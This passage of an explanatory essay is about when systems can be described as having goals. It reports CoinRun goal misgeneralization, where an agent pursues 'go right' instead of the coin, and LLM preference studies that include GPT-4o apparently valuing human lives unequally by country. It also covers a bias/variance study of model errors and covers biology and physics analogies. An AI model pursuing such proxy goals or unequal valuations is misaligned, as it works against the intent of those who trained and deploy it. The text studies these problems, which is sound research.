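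This would not have been clear from its score alone. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59.1% could be mistaken for partial success.

The agent was still pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues checked this on a simple grid with Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices test. The test assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a walker that reliably went to its target's former location, but only 7% to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

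An observer who has seen the coin agent ignore the coin could still think it wants either to reach the wall or to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through and kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the component that estimates how well the game is going, gave its highest values just before the wall. So "it wants to move right" predicts the agent's behavior but not the critic's estimates.

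During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* also reports a different training method that recovered the coin as the goal without any reward in the new levels. Before a trained system moves to new surroundings, an observer should therefore list everything that coincided with success in the old ones and treat each item as a possible goal.

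### Systems without a single goal

The wall experiment revealed a disagreement between two parts of one program. Animals can contain such disagreements too, even when each copy of a gene has an equal chance of being inherited. Suppose a mouse fetus can draw extra nourishment from its mother. This raises its chance of surviving by 0.2 but reduces the number of surviving pups in her later litters, which other males will father, by 0.6 (both numbers are invented). A gene the fetus inherited from its mother has an even chance of being in each of those later pups, so on average it gains 0.2 copies through the fetus and loses 0.3 through the later pups. A gene from the father is in none of the later pups, so it gains 0.2 copies and loses none.

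In mice, a gene for a hormone that makes the fetus grow is active only in the copy inherited from the father, and a gene that helps remove this hormone is active only in the copy from the mother. "The fetus wants to grow as large as it can" and "the fetus wants to spare its mother" each account for only one of these genes. A biologist can do better by working out what size the genes from each parent favour and expecting a size between the two.

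People's words can conflict with their actions. A man with a bad cough, for example, may insist he is well but avoid doctors and quietly update his will. Dennett thinks that in cases of self-deception there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. He compares describing such a person to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. An observer can still predict the man's behavior by listing separately what he will say and what he will arrange in private.

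Researchers disagree about whether language models have consistent preferences at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

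P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no such numbers fit well. A model that answered at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The formula also fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also found that GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on the country.

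Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated that comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally when it had to favour one side, but answered "no preference" for every pair when it had that option. Khan and colleagues found similar instability in four other models. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When models rated job applicants' cover letters, their apparent preferences changed on three of six cultural dimensions if they were asked for reasons first.

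These results are compatible. A shopper may not care which of two identical tins he gets and still reach for the left one every time. A forced choice would record that habit as a preference. Combining both orders removes a habit of answering "A", but it also makes the model look indifferent and hides how much its answer depended on the layout. However, "no preference" may just be what training has taught GPT-4o to say about human lives. One could test this by offering it a choice between 100 lives in one country and 101 in another. A model that valued all lives equally should choose the larger number, whichever country it was in.

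Khan and colleagues also scored the answers by averaging ratings instead of fitting utilities, and they don't claim that such tests are worthless. Whether AI systems have values remains an open question, and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes it as a matter of debate even though it uses the same fitting method. At present, anyone predicting a model's stated preference should know the exact wording and the permitted answers, as well as the fitted utilities.

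### Errors that serve no goal

A language model's mistakes could come from steady pursuit of the wrong goal or from inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much comes from each. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

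For a program that has to pass a single test, this measure equals the success rate, so improving the program automatically makes its failures look less coherent. If it passes 90% of the time, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 0.9. If it passes 10% of the time, the incoherence is 0.1. The measure is more informative with several tests. A program that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its incoherence is 0.

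The main result doesn't seem to come from this property. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. Errors also varied more in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same task, although both groups were about equally successful.

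The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

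When errors scatter like this, no hidden goal will predict them. The intended goal still predicts most of what a capable model does, and averaging several attempts brings the result closer to what that goal predicts. With o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. Averaging can't help once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

These findings don't rule out consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. All the tasks used to measure bias had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues think training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect consistent errors to dominate where training has rewarded something else. The coin agent made consistent errors even though its reward was correct, because its training levels left the goal ambiguous.

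### Goal language without design

Electric current takes every available path at once, so the electrician who told Dennett that lightning sometimes takes a second-best path by mistake was not quite right. Suppose a stroke of 30,000 amperes can reach the ground through a 10-ohm conductor or a 90-ohm pump. If only resistance matters, which is a simplification for something as brief as lightning, the conductor carries 27,000 amperes and the pump 3,000. Someone who took the electrician literally might think the pump was safe unless the lightning made a mistake.

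The current does divide exactly as if it had a different goal, to waste as little energy as possible. The heat produced in each path is proportional to the path's resistance times the square of the current through it. Of all the ways to divide the current between the two paths, the nine-to-one split produces the least heat, 10% less than sending everything through the conductor.

Much of physics has this form. Suppose somebody throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height T seconds later. For any path the ball might take, a physicist can calculate the action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the whole flight. Consider paths whose height at time t is at(T − t), where a larger a means a higher throw. For a ball of mass m under gravity g, the action is

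S = (mT³ / 6)(a² − ga).

The action is smallest when a = g/2, which gives the path a real ball follows. On a two-second flight, the ball rises 4.9 metres. The ball seems to compare all the ways of reaching the catcher's hand and choose the one with the least action.

This description is very short and, unlike the lectern's wish to stay put, predicts something an observer may not already know. But the goal adds no predictive power, because Newton's law of motion is just as short and gives the same path without mentioning a goal. The physicist also supplied the end point. If the catcher steps away while the ball is in the air, the ball doesn't change course, whereas a dog running after the catcher would. Over long enough motions, some systems don't even follow the path of least action, but one whose action is unaffected by tiny changes to the path.

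The ball's "goal" is in one way more reliable than a turtle hatchling's. A lit road can draw a hatchling away from the sea, which its behaviour evolved to reach. No change of surroundings can cause this kind of failure in a ball, because its behaviour didn't evolve to achieve anything.
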